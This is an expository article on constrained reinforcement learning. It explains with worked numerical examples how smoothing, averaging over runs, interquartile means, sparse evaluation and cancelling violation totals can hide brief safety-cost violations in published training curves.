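# How reporting conventions hide brief safety violations in training and evaluation curves

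## Costs, limits and the layers of averaging behind a safety curve

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. Some of the actions it tries are dangerous, so safety researchers also record a cost, a second number that goes up whenever the system does something unsafe. They publish a graph of the cost during training and a table of its value at the end. Both show averages, usually averages of other averages, which can hide a short or rare violation.

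### A robot, a goal and some hazards

In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes a simple one. A small robot with one motor for turning and one for driving moves around a flat floor. It earns reward for approaching a green circle and a bonus for reaching it, and then a new circle appears elsewhere. The floor also has hazards, which are flat patches the robot can drive over but should avoid. Each time step has a cost of 1 if the robot is in a hazard and 0 otherwise. An episode (one attempt at the task from start to finish) lasts 1,000 steps, and each new episode has a new random layout. Hazards often lie on the way to the goal, so a robot trained only to maximize reward drives through them.

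A designer could simply subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell before training how large the penalty should be. If it is too small the robot learns to ignore the hazards, and if it is too large the robot may learn nothing at all. They prefer to keep reward and cost apart and to put a limit on the cost. The formal name for this set-up is a constrained Markov decision process. Write $\pi$ for the policy, the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$, and $d$ for the cost limit. The problem is then

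$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an expected value, the average over all the layouts the robot might meet and the random choices it might make. Ray and colleagues set $d$ at 25, which allows the robot 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor benchmark that keeps the same framework, with room for several costs, each with its own limit, and adds tasks such as making a robot walk without exceeding a set speed.

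### The limit is itself an average

Because of that $\mathbb{E}$, the constraint limits the mean cost across episodes but not the cost of each episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with cost 0 in 90 episodes and cost 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well below a limit of 25, even though one episode in ten reaches four times that limit.

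They also measured real cases. Constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm designed to stay within the limit at every update, had a mean cost of 19 on the robot task above, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. This is a clear case of a mean within the limit hiding a dangerous tail, although the comparison uses only three training runs with 100 test episodes each, so each run's tail figure comes from ten episodes. Hardly anyone would want to use the policy, since its return (total reward per episode) was only 2.9. Three other algorithms earned about 25, but broke the limit even on average. The mean was a fair guide for a different algorithm on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, where the mean cost was 2.9, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 6.1, and the return was high.

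An episode's total cost can also hide violations. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that a system can break a safety condition at particular steps and still keep its total for the episode under the limit. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the total, twenty separate one-step contacts with a hazard and one twenty-step stay in the middle of it both add up to 20.

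### From one step to one table entry

Five layers of data usually separate a single unsafe step from a published number. The counts below are for the two simpler robots in the Safety Gym experiments.

| Layer | What one record is | How many | Usual summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | A cost of 0 or 1 | 1,000 per episode | Sum |
| Episode | The total cost of one attempt | 30 per epoch | Mean |
| Epoch (one batch of episodes between policy updates) | One point on the training curve | About 333 per run | Last value, or mean of the last few; curves often smoothed |
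| Run (one complete training from one random starting number, or seed) | One curve and one final value | 3 per task | Mean, often with a shaded band for the spread |
| Task | The mean over the runs | 18 in the full suite | Mean, after rescaling each task |

A single row of three numbers summarises each algorithm's results on the full Safety Gym suite, which cover about 2.2 million training episodes. That total includes the suite's third robot, a four-legged one that trains for ten times as many steps as the others.

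Here, a spike is a violation that lasts for a small part of training or occurs in a small share of episodes. An unsmoothed curve from a single run shows the first kind, such as when the mean cost exceeds the limit for five epochs out of 333. With the second kind, one episode in thirty might go far over the limit while the other twenty-nine are clean. The epoch's mean may then stay below the limit. If it does, no curve of epoch means can show the violation, smoothed or not. Smoothing and averaging over runs also flatten the first kind, by an amount that depends on how much data goes into each average.

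Plotting practice varies even among careful authors. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) smooths some of its cost curves but plots individual runs elsewhere. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) plots all 500 logged points of some runs without smoothing over time, though each line is a mean over five runs.

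### Violations in training and violations after it

A violation during training and a violation by the finished policy are different events. Which of them matters depends on where the training happens.

The training curve is worth checking even in a simulator, where a robot that drives through a hazard harms nobody and the finished policy is what counts. If the cost was fluctuating when training stopped, the finished policy depends on when it stopped.

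On a real machine, every violation in training is a real accident or at least, in the example Stooke and colleagues use, wear and tear on the robot and its surroundings. They therefore require every policy during training, not only the final one, to keep the expected cost within the limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets the same requirement and tests it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. The car started with a policy trained on recorded driving data and kept learning on the track. It stayed safe throughout with a method that enforced the limit on each of several learned estimates of the cost, but ran up higher costs while learning with a method that enforced the limit only on their average. The experiment covers only three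 runs, but it shows collisions that a table of final policies would omit. Even this stricter requirement limits only the expected cost, so a policy that meets it can still have a bad episode.

A deployed system runs one fixed policy repeatedly, so what matters is how often its episodes go wrong and how badly. A training curve gives only a rough estimate of this, partly because it describes a different policy. During training the robot adds randomness to its actions to explore, whereas Tetteh and Fleming, for example, remove that randomness before testing the final policy on new layouts.

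### Why the cost swings around the limit

Many safety algorithms use a Lagrangian method. The system maximises its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, where $\lambda$ is a penalty weight that changes after each batch of episodes:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_{\text{old}} + K\,(\text{mean cost} - d)\big).$$

The constant $K$ sets how fast the weight adjusts. With a limit of 25, a mean cost of 45 raises the weight by $20K$ and a mean cost of 15 lowers it by $10K$. Only the mean enters the formula, so, as Tetteh and Fleming note, two policies with the same mean cost produce the same adjustment, however different their worst episodes are.

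The penalty weight $\lambda$ lags behind the cost. Suppose the robot has learned to reach goals quickly and its cost has climbed to 45, over the limit of 25, while $\lambda$ is still small. The weight grows a little each epoch, and after a while the cost begins to fall. The weight keeps growing while the cost is over the limit, so it peaks only when the cost gets back to 25. The heavy penalty then pushes the cost down further, perhaps to 10, and the robot gives up reward by being overcautious. The weight shrinks as long as the cost stays under 25. Eventually the penalty is too weak to hold the cost down, and the cost rises past the limit when $\lambda$ is at its lowest.

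Engineers know this pattern from controllers that react to the accumulated sum of past errors, which they call integral control. Stooke and colleagues recognised it in the Lagrangian update and showed the characteristic lag of a quarter of a cycle between the cost and the weight. The mathematics goes back to an analysis of constrained optimisation that Platt and Barr published in 1988. If $x$ stands for the parameters of the policy, $g(x)$ for the amount by which the constraint is off target and $\alpha$ for the speed of the weight's adjustment, the combined system obeys

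$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\nabla g(x) = 0 ,$$

which is the equation of a damped spring. The last term pulls the system back towards the limit, and the matrix $A$, which depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost, supplies the friction. When $A$ is positive definite (there is friction in every direction) the swings die out and the system settles on a solution that satisfies the constraint. It may well overshoot several times before that. Proofs that Lagrangian methods converge have also relied on the weight moving more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues observe that this can mean many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect.

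A larger $K$ makes the swings shorter and smaller, but in their experiments it also made the weight jump between extremes, and the robot's final return dropped. Their remedy adds two terms to the update, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast the cost is rising. It damped most of the swings in the tasks they tried. Zhang and colleagues object that it adds settings to tune, and they cite evidence that it often does no better than the plain update. The problem is still open, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for it.

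Yu and colleagues trained the Ant walker with the Lagrangian version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a very common training algorithm. Its final mean cost was 22.46, under the limit of 25, so a results table would record a pass. In the complete training logs, however, 38.7% of updates were over the limit. For Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the final mean was 13.49, and 41.7% of updates were over the limit. The percentages come from a rerun, not the runs that produced the final costs, so the two sets of figures correspond only loosely, but it is hard to see how that could explain a gap this large.

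The other reported measurements allow a rough estimate of how long and how large the violations were. On Ant, the cost crossed the limit in either direction at 5.2% of updates, which implies that a typical stretch above the limit lasted about fifteen updates. The average excess during those stretches was around 8, for a cost of about 33. These violations were long and moderate rather than brief spikes, and they took up more than a third of training. A report of the final cost omits them, just as it omits a brief violation.

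### The Safety Gym protocol

Before 2019 the field had no agreed way to compare safety during training. According to Ray and colleagues, some papers set cost curves side by side and preferred the algorithm that appeared to have fewer or smaller "constraint-violating spikes", while others counted how often the system entered an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues wanted to replace the visual comparison with a number that covered everything the system did in training, not just its behaviour in separate tests. Their protocol reports the final policy's average reward and average cost per episode, along with the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps.

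The cost rate is easy to interpret. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, a rate of 0.025 or less means that training episodes respected the limit on average. Ray and colleagues admitted that the choice was "potentially controversial", but argued that a lower rate directly means fewer unsafe things happened and that the rate allows comparison between runs of different lengths. They also counted every unit of cost, including cost below the limit, reasoning that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. A year later, Stooke and colleagues added up only the amounts above the limit. It also matters whether safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in such a total. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) treats totals with and without this offsetting as separate goals.

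Ray and colleagues acknowledged the main weakness, which is that a run that oscillates violently can have the same cost rate as a steady one. Episodes that alternate between costs of 0 and 50 give a rate of 0.025, and so do episodes that all have a cost of 25. A very long run can also dilute a bad beginning. Suppose the robot spends half its time inside hazards for the first 100 episodes of a 10,000-episode run, with a cost of 500 in each, and the other 9,900 episodes have a cost of 20 each. The run still passes, with a cost rate of 0.0248.

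To compare algorithms across tasks, the protocol divides each result by the corresponding result for unconstrained PPO, then averages over tasks and seeds. It sets negative violations to zero before averaging, so a safe run cannot offset an unsafe one, but safe episodes can still offset unsafe ones within a run. On the full suite, the Lagrangian version of PPO had a violation score of 0.026, against 1 for unconstrained PPO. Ray and colleagues count an average score within noise of zero as success, and concluded that Lagrangian methods enforce the limit "more-or-less reliably". They rank any policy that meets the limit above any that fails it, and use reward and cost rate to compare those that meet it. Whether a policy meets the limit depends on mean cost at the end of training, so an earlier spike can affect an algorithm's rank only through the cost rate.

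## How much each reporting step shrinks a spike

We can calculate how much of a spike each reporting step removes by using an invented example, where we set the true cost of every episode in advance.

### One bad epoch in five runs

Suppose a team trains a robot from five random seeds. Each run has 1,000 epochs of 20 episodes, for 100,000 episodes in all. The cost limit is 25. Every episode has a cost of 15 except for four episodes in epoch 637 of one run, which each have a cost of 215, or 8.6 times the limit.

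The first step averages the cost over an epoch's episodes, which gives (16 × 15 + 4 × 215) / 20 = 55 for epoch 637. A fifth of the episodes were bad, and each had a cost 200 above the baseline, so they raised the mean by 200 / 5 = 40. In general, if a share $q$ of the episodes each have a cost $H$ above the baseline, the mean rises by $h = qH$. A single bad episode would have raised epoch 637's mean by only 10, to exactly 25, and the epoch would have met the limit despite an episode at 215.

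With four bad episodes, this run's raw curve exceeds the limit for one epoch. The table shows how high the curve would peak if the same data were presented in other ways.

| What the reader sees | Highest value (limit 25) |
|---|---|
| Cost of each episode | 215 |
| Epoch means of the affected run | 55 |
| Mean of the five runs, unsmoothed | 23 |
| The affected run, smoothed with weight 0.9 | 19 |
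| Mean of the five runs, smoothed with weight 0.9 | 15.8 |
| Interquartile mean of the five runs | 15 |
| Final checkpoint | 15 |

Only the first two rows show a violation. The cost rate also barely changes, because the four episodes add 800 to the total cost of a 20,000-episode run, or 0.04 per episode.

### Smoothing over time

Exponential smoothing replaces each point on a curve with a blend of the new value and the previous smoothed value:

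$$s_t = w\,s_{t-1} + (1-w)\,x_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the mean cost in epoch $t$, $s_t$ is the value on the smoothed curve, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. With $w = 0.9$, each new epoch has a weight of 0.1. The smoothed value is 15 before the spike and rises to 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 55 = 19 at epoch 637, so a spike of 40 in the raw cost appears as a rise of 4. The raw cost then returns to 15, but the smoothed curve falls slowly, to 18.6 and then 18.2, and takes about seven epochs to lose half of its rise.

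A longer spike loses less. If the cost stays $h$ above the baseline, the smoothed curve is $(1-w)h$ above it after one epoch, $(1-w)(1+w)h$ after two and $(1-w)(1+w+w^2)h$ after three. The terms form a geometric series, so a spike lasting $L$ points reaches a peak of

$$(1 - w^L)\,h .$$

With a smoothing weight of 0.9, a spike that lasts one epoch shows 10% of its true height on the smoothed curve. A spike of five epochs shows 41%, one of ten shows 65% and one of 22 shows 90%. In the example, three epochs in a row at 55 would raise the smoothed curve to 25.8, just over the limit. By the same formula, the Ant walker's violation, estimated earlier at roughly fifteen updates, would keep 79% of its height.

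A moving average is simpler: it replaces each point with the plain mean of $W$ neighbouring points. A spike then peaks at

$$h \cdot \min(L/W,\; 1).$$

A ten-epoch moving average also gives 19 in the example, but the spike appears as a flat step ten epochs wide. The two methods differ more for longer spikes. A ten-epoch spike fills the moving-average window and appears at full height, while exponential smoothing with weight 0.9 shows 65% of its height.

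Both methods spread the extra cost over time without changing its total, apart from effects at the ends of the curve. The excess of 40 in epoch 637 becomes 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on, which still adds up to 40. But the amount above the limit falls from 30 on the raw curve to zero on the smoothed one, so counting the violating epochs or adding up how far they exceeded the limit requires the raw data.

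### What a plotting tool does with the same data

Many machine-learning researchers log and plot their training runs with software from Weights & Biases. According to the company's *Smooth line plots*, the software can smooth curves with a plain exponential average, a moving average, a Gaussian average or a time-weighted exponential average, which is the default. The company's help page *What formula do you use for your smoothing algorithm?* states that the plain exponential average matches the one in TensorBoard, a similar tool from Google.

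The formula above leaves out one correction in the plain version. The running value starts at zero, which would make the first few points too low, so the software divides the result at point $t$ by $1 - w^t$. A one-epoch spike at epoch $t$ then shows a height of $(1-w)h/(1-w^t)$, which makes early spikes larger. If the bad epoch in the example were epoch 4, the smoothed curve would reach 26.6 and exceed the limit. At epoch 5 it would reach 24.8. By epoch 50 the correction has almost no effect.

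The time-weighted default also adjusts for the spacing between points. It raises the square root of the user's setting to a power proportional to the gap between neighbouring points, measured as a share of the whole axis. The weight per epoch therefore usually differs from the setting. With a setting of 0.9, if the gap is one unit on the tool's internal scale, the weight is 0.949 and the spike in the example peaks at 17.1. If the gap is two units, the weight is 0.9 and the peak is 19. The scaling makes curves with different logging intervals comparable, but it also means that readers cannot tell how much of a short spike is missing if the caption gives only the setting.

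By default, the software keeps the original data on the chart as a faint line behind the smoothed one. This is a good safeguard, but a long run may have more points than the chart can draw. Weights & Biases' *Point aggregation* explains that the default mode divides the horizontal axis into buckets and draws the line through the last value in each. It also computes each bucket's minimum and maximum for a shaded band, which is off by default. If each bucket covers four epochs, a one-epoch spike has a one-in-four chance of appearing on the line. Weights & Biases describes this mode as preserving spikes, which is true of the band and the zoomed-in view, but not always of the line.

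Other settings remove more of the spike. One option for grouping runs sorts their points into up to 250 buckets and averages each bucket. For the five runs of 1,000 epochs, each bucket would hold four epochs from five runs, and the spike would appear as 17. A faster mode plots 1,500 randomly chosen points, and Weights & Biases warns that it sometimes leaves out spikes. With 15,000 points in the log, a spike one point wide would have a one in ten chance of appearing. The full log is still available to download.

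These losses come from design choices that developers can change. Trainy, another tool for following training runs, plots the mean of each bucket by default, with a band from minimum to maximum. It also offers a method that picks a real data point from each bucket to preserve the shape of the curve, so a one-step spike stays in the line.

Sometimes the data are smoothed before they reach any chart. In a forum thread titled *Did a default smoothing behavior recently get added?*, a user of the Ray software noticed that a logged metric had become much smoother than three weeks earlier. Someone replied that the cause was the logger in RLlib, Ray's reinforcement-learning library, which by default gives each new value a weight of 0.01. A forum answer is weak evidence of what a library does across its versions, but if this one is right, the cost of 55 would enter such a log as 15.4, and the faint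 "original" line on a chart would also be smoothed.

### Averaging over runs

When only one of $n$ runs has a spike of height $h$, the mean curve rises by $h/n$. In the example, the rise is 40/5 = 8, for a peak of 23. With three runs the peak would have been 28.3, and the violation would have shown. With four it would have been exactly 25. Adding runs gives a better estimate of the algorithm's average behavior but makes a single bad run harder to notice in the mean curve.

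The effects of smoothing and averaging over runs multiply, in either order. Smoothing leaves a tenth of the spike's height and averaging leaves a fifth of that, so 40 shrinks to 0.8. For the combined curve to pass 25, the mean cost in the bad epoch would have to be over 515. An episode's cost in Safety Gym is at most 1,000, and even if all four bad episodes reached that maximum, the published curve would peak at 18.9.

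A shaded band can help show the spike. At epoch 637 the five unsmoothed costs are 15, 15, 15, 15 and 55, with a standard deviation of 17.9, so a band of one standard deviation on each side of the mean reaches 40.9. If the team smooths each run first, the standard deviation falls to 1.8 and the band reaches only 17.6.

The effect appears in real training data. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained DQN, a standard algorithm, 50 times on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They ranked the runs by average return and plotted the middle one. Its return varied considerably more from step to step than the mean curve did. They warn that individual runs can be erratic while their mean looks smooth. In *Open RL Benchmark*, Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about averaging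 hiding unusual runs. Both papers discuss reward, but averaging affects cost in the same way.

#### The interquartile mean

Some researchers replace the ordinary mean with the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. This makes it less sensitive to a single extreme value, which here hides the spike. At epoch 637, the highest of the five costs is 55. A quarter of five runs is 1.25, so the IQM drops the 55 whether the software rounds down to one run or works with fractions. The remaining values are all 15, so the IQM is 15, the same as in every other epoch, and it would still be 15 if the highest cost had been 1,000. An IQM taken across runs at each point cannot show a spike that affects no more than a quarter of the runs at any one time.

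Patterson and colleagues recommend the statistic mainly for combining many different tasks, where a few very easy or nearly impossible ones would distort the mean. They object to using it to discard bad runs on a single task. In some of their DQN runs, the agent flew off into space on Lunar Lander or learned to jump off the cliff immediately on Cliff World. Those runs are part of the algorithm's behavior and may be the most important part for safety.

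#### The same problem in animal learning

Psychologists have argued about averaged curves since the 1930s. In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined records from several standard conditioning experiments and argued that the gradual textbook learning curve is an artefact of averaging over a group. Individual animals often jumped abruptly from an untrained to a trained level of responding, but at different times. If 20 rats each jump from 0 to 1 on a different day, the group mean climbs by 0.05 a day for 20 days. The $h/n$ formula applies here too, although these jumps are permanent and spikes are temporary. A 2022 review, *Slow or sudden*, likewise concludes that group averages obscure how quickly many animals go from naive to expert.

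Smoothing can also hide sudden changes in performance. In *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, the usual method, a moving window followed by an average over 20 subjects, produced a smooth S-shaped curve that showed none of the real jumps caused by breaks between training sessions.

Smooth averages don't always hide abrupt changes. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, followed Gallistel and colleagues' suggestion and fitted a curve to each rat separately. The rats often started responding only after a delay, but their responding then increased relatively gradually. A smooth group curve is consistent with either abrupt or gradual change in individuals, and we can tell which occurred only from the individual records.

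### Runs that swing out of step

The Lagrangian methods described earlier often make the cost swing above and below the limit. Here every run misbehaves, not just one, so dividing by $n$ gives the wrong answer. Suppose the cost in run $i$ follows a wave

$$x_i(t) = b + A \sin(\omega t + \varphi_i),$$

where $b$ is the level it swings around, $A$ is the size of the swing, $\omega$ sets its speed and $\varphi_i$ is the phase, meaning the point in the cycle where that run starts. If all the phases are equal, the mean over runs swings just as much as each run does. If they are spread evenly around the cycle, the highs and lows cancel and the mean is a flat line at $b$.

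Random phases fall in between. Each run adds a wave of amplitude $A/n$ to the mean. When the phases are independent, the squared amplitudes add on average to $n \times (A/n)^2 = A^2/n$, so the typical amplitude of the mean is $A/\sqrt{n}$. With 25 runs, the mean curve keeps about a fifth of the amplitude of an oscillation shared by all runs, compared with one twenty-fifth of the height of a spike in a single run.

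If ten runs each swing between 5 and 35 around a level of 20, and the limit is 25, each run is over the limit about 39% of the time. Their mean typically swings by only 15/√10, or about 4.7, on either side of 20, so the mean curve peaks at about 24.7 and appears to comply throughout. Roughly a third of such ten-run averages would still rise above 25, because their phases happen to lie closer together.

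Out-of-step runs can also make an algorithm look as if it is settling down. Runs tend to start roughly in step because they all begin with an untrained robot and the same penalty weight, so the first overshoot shows clearly in the mean. As random differences build up, the runs drift apart, and the swings in the mean curve shrink from 15 to about 5 even though no single run has become steadier. Plotting the runs separately would distinguish this from real damping.

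Smoothing over time flattens oscillation even within one run. Exponential smoothing with weight 0.9 reduces a wave that repeats every 20 epochs to 32% of its size, which would bring the peak of 35 down to 24.8. It leaves 86% of a wave that repeats every 100 epochs. (Highs and lows can also cancel in a running total of violations, which is a separate problem.)

### Tests that miss the spike

Many researchers pause training every $k$ epochs to test the current policy. If a spike lasts $L$ epochs and is equally likely to begin at any time, the chance that a test falls within it is $\min(L/k, 1)$. Testing every tenth epoch therefore catches a one-epoch spike one time in ten, and testing only the final checkpoint of a 1,000-epoch run catches it one time in 1,000. In the example, tests at epochs 630 and 640 would both give a cost of 15 and miss the spike.

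A test at the right moment can still miss. If each test episode has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance that all $n$ of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of catching at least one violation is

$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

In epoch 637 a fifth of the episodes were bad. If $p$ is 0.2 for that policy, ten test episodes would include at least one bad episode 89% of the time. But there is only a one-in-ten chance of testing in that epoch, so the overall chance of seeing a bad episode is about 9%.

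Rare violations need far more episodes. When one episode in a hundred is bad, ten test episodes catch it 10% of the time and 100 catch it 63% of the time, and it takes 299 to reach 95%. Even then, someone has to look at the individual episodes. One episode costing 215 among 99 that cost 15 gives a test mean of 17, so a team that records only the mean has a violation in its data and a pass in its table. (How high the true rate could still be after a clean test is a question for interval estimates.)

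The formula assumes that the test episodes are independent. A team that uses the same ten layouts in every test gets fewer new chances to see a violation than it runs episodes, because a hazard that appears in none of those layouts will never cause a violation in those tests.

The same calculation works for whole runs. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs did very badly on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task. The chance that ten runs include none of these is 0.95^10, or about 60%. One such sample they drew overestimated the average performance and underestimated the variation between runs. They report that about 20 runs were enough for accurate confidence intervals in this case. That seems optimistic as a general rule, because 20 runs would still include no bad run about 36% of the time.

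Experimenters often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, which can also shrink a spike. Patterson and colleagues compared cut-offs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps on Mountain Car. Short cut-offs limited how bad the worst results could get, which made the algorithm look better and more consistent. A cut-off also limits a cost that is summed over steps. If each step adds at most 1, an episode that stops after 200 steps cannot record a cost of 215.

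### When smoothing does no harm

Smoothing can help people notice a problem. Stanford DAWN's *Automatic Time Series Smoothing with ASAP* (2017) reports that smoothed charts made people up to 38% more accurate at finding anomalies, and up to 44% faster. In one of its examples, a raw plot of two centuries of monthly temperatures in England mostly shows the difference between summer and winter, while a 25-year moving average brings out the warming since the 1900s. Smoothing helps with changes that last much longer than the smoothing window. For safety curves, a smoothing weight of 0.9 keeps at least 95% of any violation that lasts 29 epochs or more. It shows a steady rise $w/(1-w)$ epochs late, which is nine epochs in this case. This delay matters if someone is watching the curve to decide when to stop training, but hardly matters in a published graph.

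Smoothing also helps statistically, because the mean of 20 episodes is a noisy estimate of the expected cost. Suppose a policy has a constant expected cost of 15, but single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 45 because most are clean and a few are bad. The epoch means then have a standard deviation of about 10, and the raw curve exceeds the limit of 25 in roughly one epoch in six, even though the policy always satisfies the constraint. Exponential smoothing with weight $w$ multiplies this noise by $\sqrt{(1-w)/(1+w)}$, which is 0.23 for $w = 0.9$, and the false alarms nearly disappear.

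When the policy changes slowly, the smoothed curve is therefore the better guide to whether the expected cost meets the limit. Adding the values for the worst epoch and the worst episode to the caption, 55 and 215 in the example, would show readers that bad episodes still happened.

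## Theory: violation totals that cancel and totals that do not

Researchers can add up the violations over all of training instead of plotting a curve. This avoids the smoothing window, but the total depends heavily on whether an episode below the limit counts as a negative violation.

### Two ways to add up violations

Let $J_t$ be the expected cost per episode of the policy that the system uses in episode $t$, $d$ the cost limit and $T$ the number of training episodes. The weak violation total is

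$$R_{\text{weak}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (J_t - d),$$

and the strong violation total is

$$R_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(0,\; J_t - d).$$

An episode under the limit subtracts from the weak total but adds nothing to the strong one. Suppose the limit is 25 and a learner alternates between policies with expected costs of 35 and 15. After 1,000 episodes, the 500 unsafe episodes have added 5,000 to both totals, and the 500 safe ones have subtracted 5,000 from the weak total, so the weak total is 0 and the strong total is 5,000.

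Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguished the weak total from the strong one and called the offsetting "error cancellations". They pointed out that an upper bound on the strong total also bounds the weak one, but not vice versa. The Safety Gym cost rate is a form of weak total, computed from actual rather than expected costs. Stooke and colleagues' sum of the amounts above the limit is a strong total.

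Rewards can cancel too. Theorists measure reward by regret, the gap between the expected return of the best safe policy and that of the learner's policy. An unsafe policy often earns more than any safe one, so its regret is negative and offsets the regret of overcautious episodes. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* with an investor who has a budget of 0.5 per round. A risky option costs 0.9, a cautious one 0.1 and a middle one exactly 0.5. Alternating between the first two earns as much as always choosing the middle one, and the weak total is zero even though the investor goes 0.4 over budget every second round.

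Cancellation is reasonable for some constraints. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a wireless network that must keep its average connectivity above a target, where a good hour can plausibly make up for a bad one. Cancellation is much harder to defend in driving, because extra caution in later episodes cannot compensate for a crash, as Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. Even the strong total reflects that harm poorly, because one breach of 100 adds as much to it as a hundred breaches of 1.

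### Why the weak total stays small while the policies swing

In the Lagrangian methods described earlier, the penalty weight $\lambda$ rises by $K$ times the violation after each update, and it never falls below zero. It is therefore almost a running record of the weak total. If the method updates after every episode, adding up all the updates gives

$$R_{\text{weak}} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{T+1} - \lambda_1}{K}.$$

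Suppose $K$ is 0.01 and the weight starts at 0 and never rises above 2. Then the weak total can never exceed 200, however long training lasts. Over 10,000 episodes, the average cost is therefore at most 0.02 above the limit, even if the costs of individual policies swing between 10 and 45 throughout.

Theorists call this convergence on average. They often express it through a mixture policy, which picks one of the $T$ training policies at random before each episode and follows it to the end. The expected cost of the mixture is the mean of the $J_t$. Proofs such as the one in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) rely on this identity. For the alternating learner, the mixture has an expected cost of 25 and satisfies the constraint, although each policy it can pick has an expected cost of either 35 or 15.

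Lu and colleagues object that a mixture requires storing every policy from training, and that its guarantee holds only on average over the random choice of policy, so any single policy may break the limit badly. Researchers often don't intend to run the mixture. In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), it is "a purely analytical device" that the algorithm never computes or executes. In a small problem, a single policy that takes each action in each state as often as the mixture does has the same expected reward and cost. But Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) note in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* that averaging policies is impractical for the neural networks of deep reinforcement learning.

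A stronger property is convergence of the last policy, also called last-iterate convergence. Here the policies themselves approach the best safe reward, and their violations shrink to zero. An idealised model shows how a method can converge on average without doing this. Let $x$ be the distance of the cost from the limit and $y$ the distance of the penalty weight from its ideal value. The weight rises when the cost is too high, and the cost falls when the weight is too high:

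$$\dot{x} = -y, \qquad \dot{y} = x .$$

The point $(x, y)$ moves around a circle forever. Its average position is the centre, which it never reaches. In the damped-spring equation from earlier, the friction came from the curvature of the reward and the cost. The small problems that theorists study have no such curvature, because expected reward and cost are linear in how often the system takes each action in each state.

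### From weak guarantees to strong ones

Most of these proofs concern problems with finitely many states and actions, where the learner must estimate from its own episodes how its actions change the state. After $t$ episodes the estimates typically have errors of around $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the sum $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{T}$ is about $2\sqrt{T}$. A violation total of order $\sqrt{T}$ is therefore a natural target. It grows more slowly than $T$, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero.

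Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. Two use linear programming to compute, before each episode, the best policy that satisfies the constraint under the most favourable assumptions the data still permit. Such a policy can exceed the limit only because the estimates are wrong, and the strong total is of order $\sqrt{T}$. But when there are many states, solving the linear programme before every episode takes too much computation. The other two algorithms are Lagrangian methods, which need less computation and are closer to what practitioners use. Efroni and colleagues could prove only weak bounds for these. They believed the difference was not an artefact of their analysis, and left open whether any Lagrangian method could have a strong guarantee.

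*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial answer. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, which penalises both the excess cost and its square, and proves a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ on the strong total. The user must supply a policy that is safe with room to spare, and the size of its safety margin. For a race car, this could be a policy that drives very slowly but stays well inside the track. The algorithm is also a dual method, so it solves a complete planning problem before each episode. Primal-dual methods, which scale best, instead make one small update to the policy and one to the penalty weight.

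#### Damping the swings

The first strong guarantee for a primal-dual method without such expensive computation came in 2024, when Müller and colleagues added regularisation. They gave the policy a small bonus for randomness, and made the penalty weight leak a little at every update:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; (1 - K\tau)\,\lambda_{\text{old}} + K\,(J - d)\big),$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of both changes. In the idealised model, they add $-\tau x$ to the first equation and $-\tau y$ to the second. The squared distance from the centre, $x^2 + y^2$, then shrinks as $e^{-2\tau s}$ over time $s$, and the circle becomes an inward spiral.

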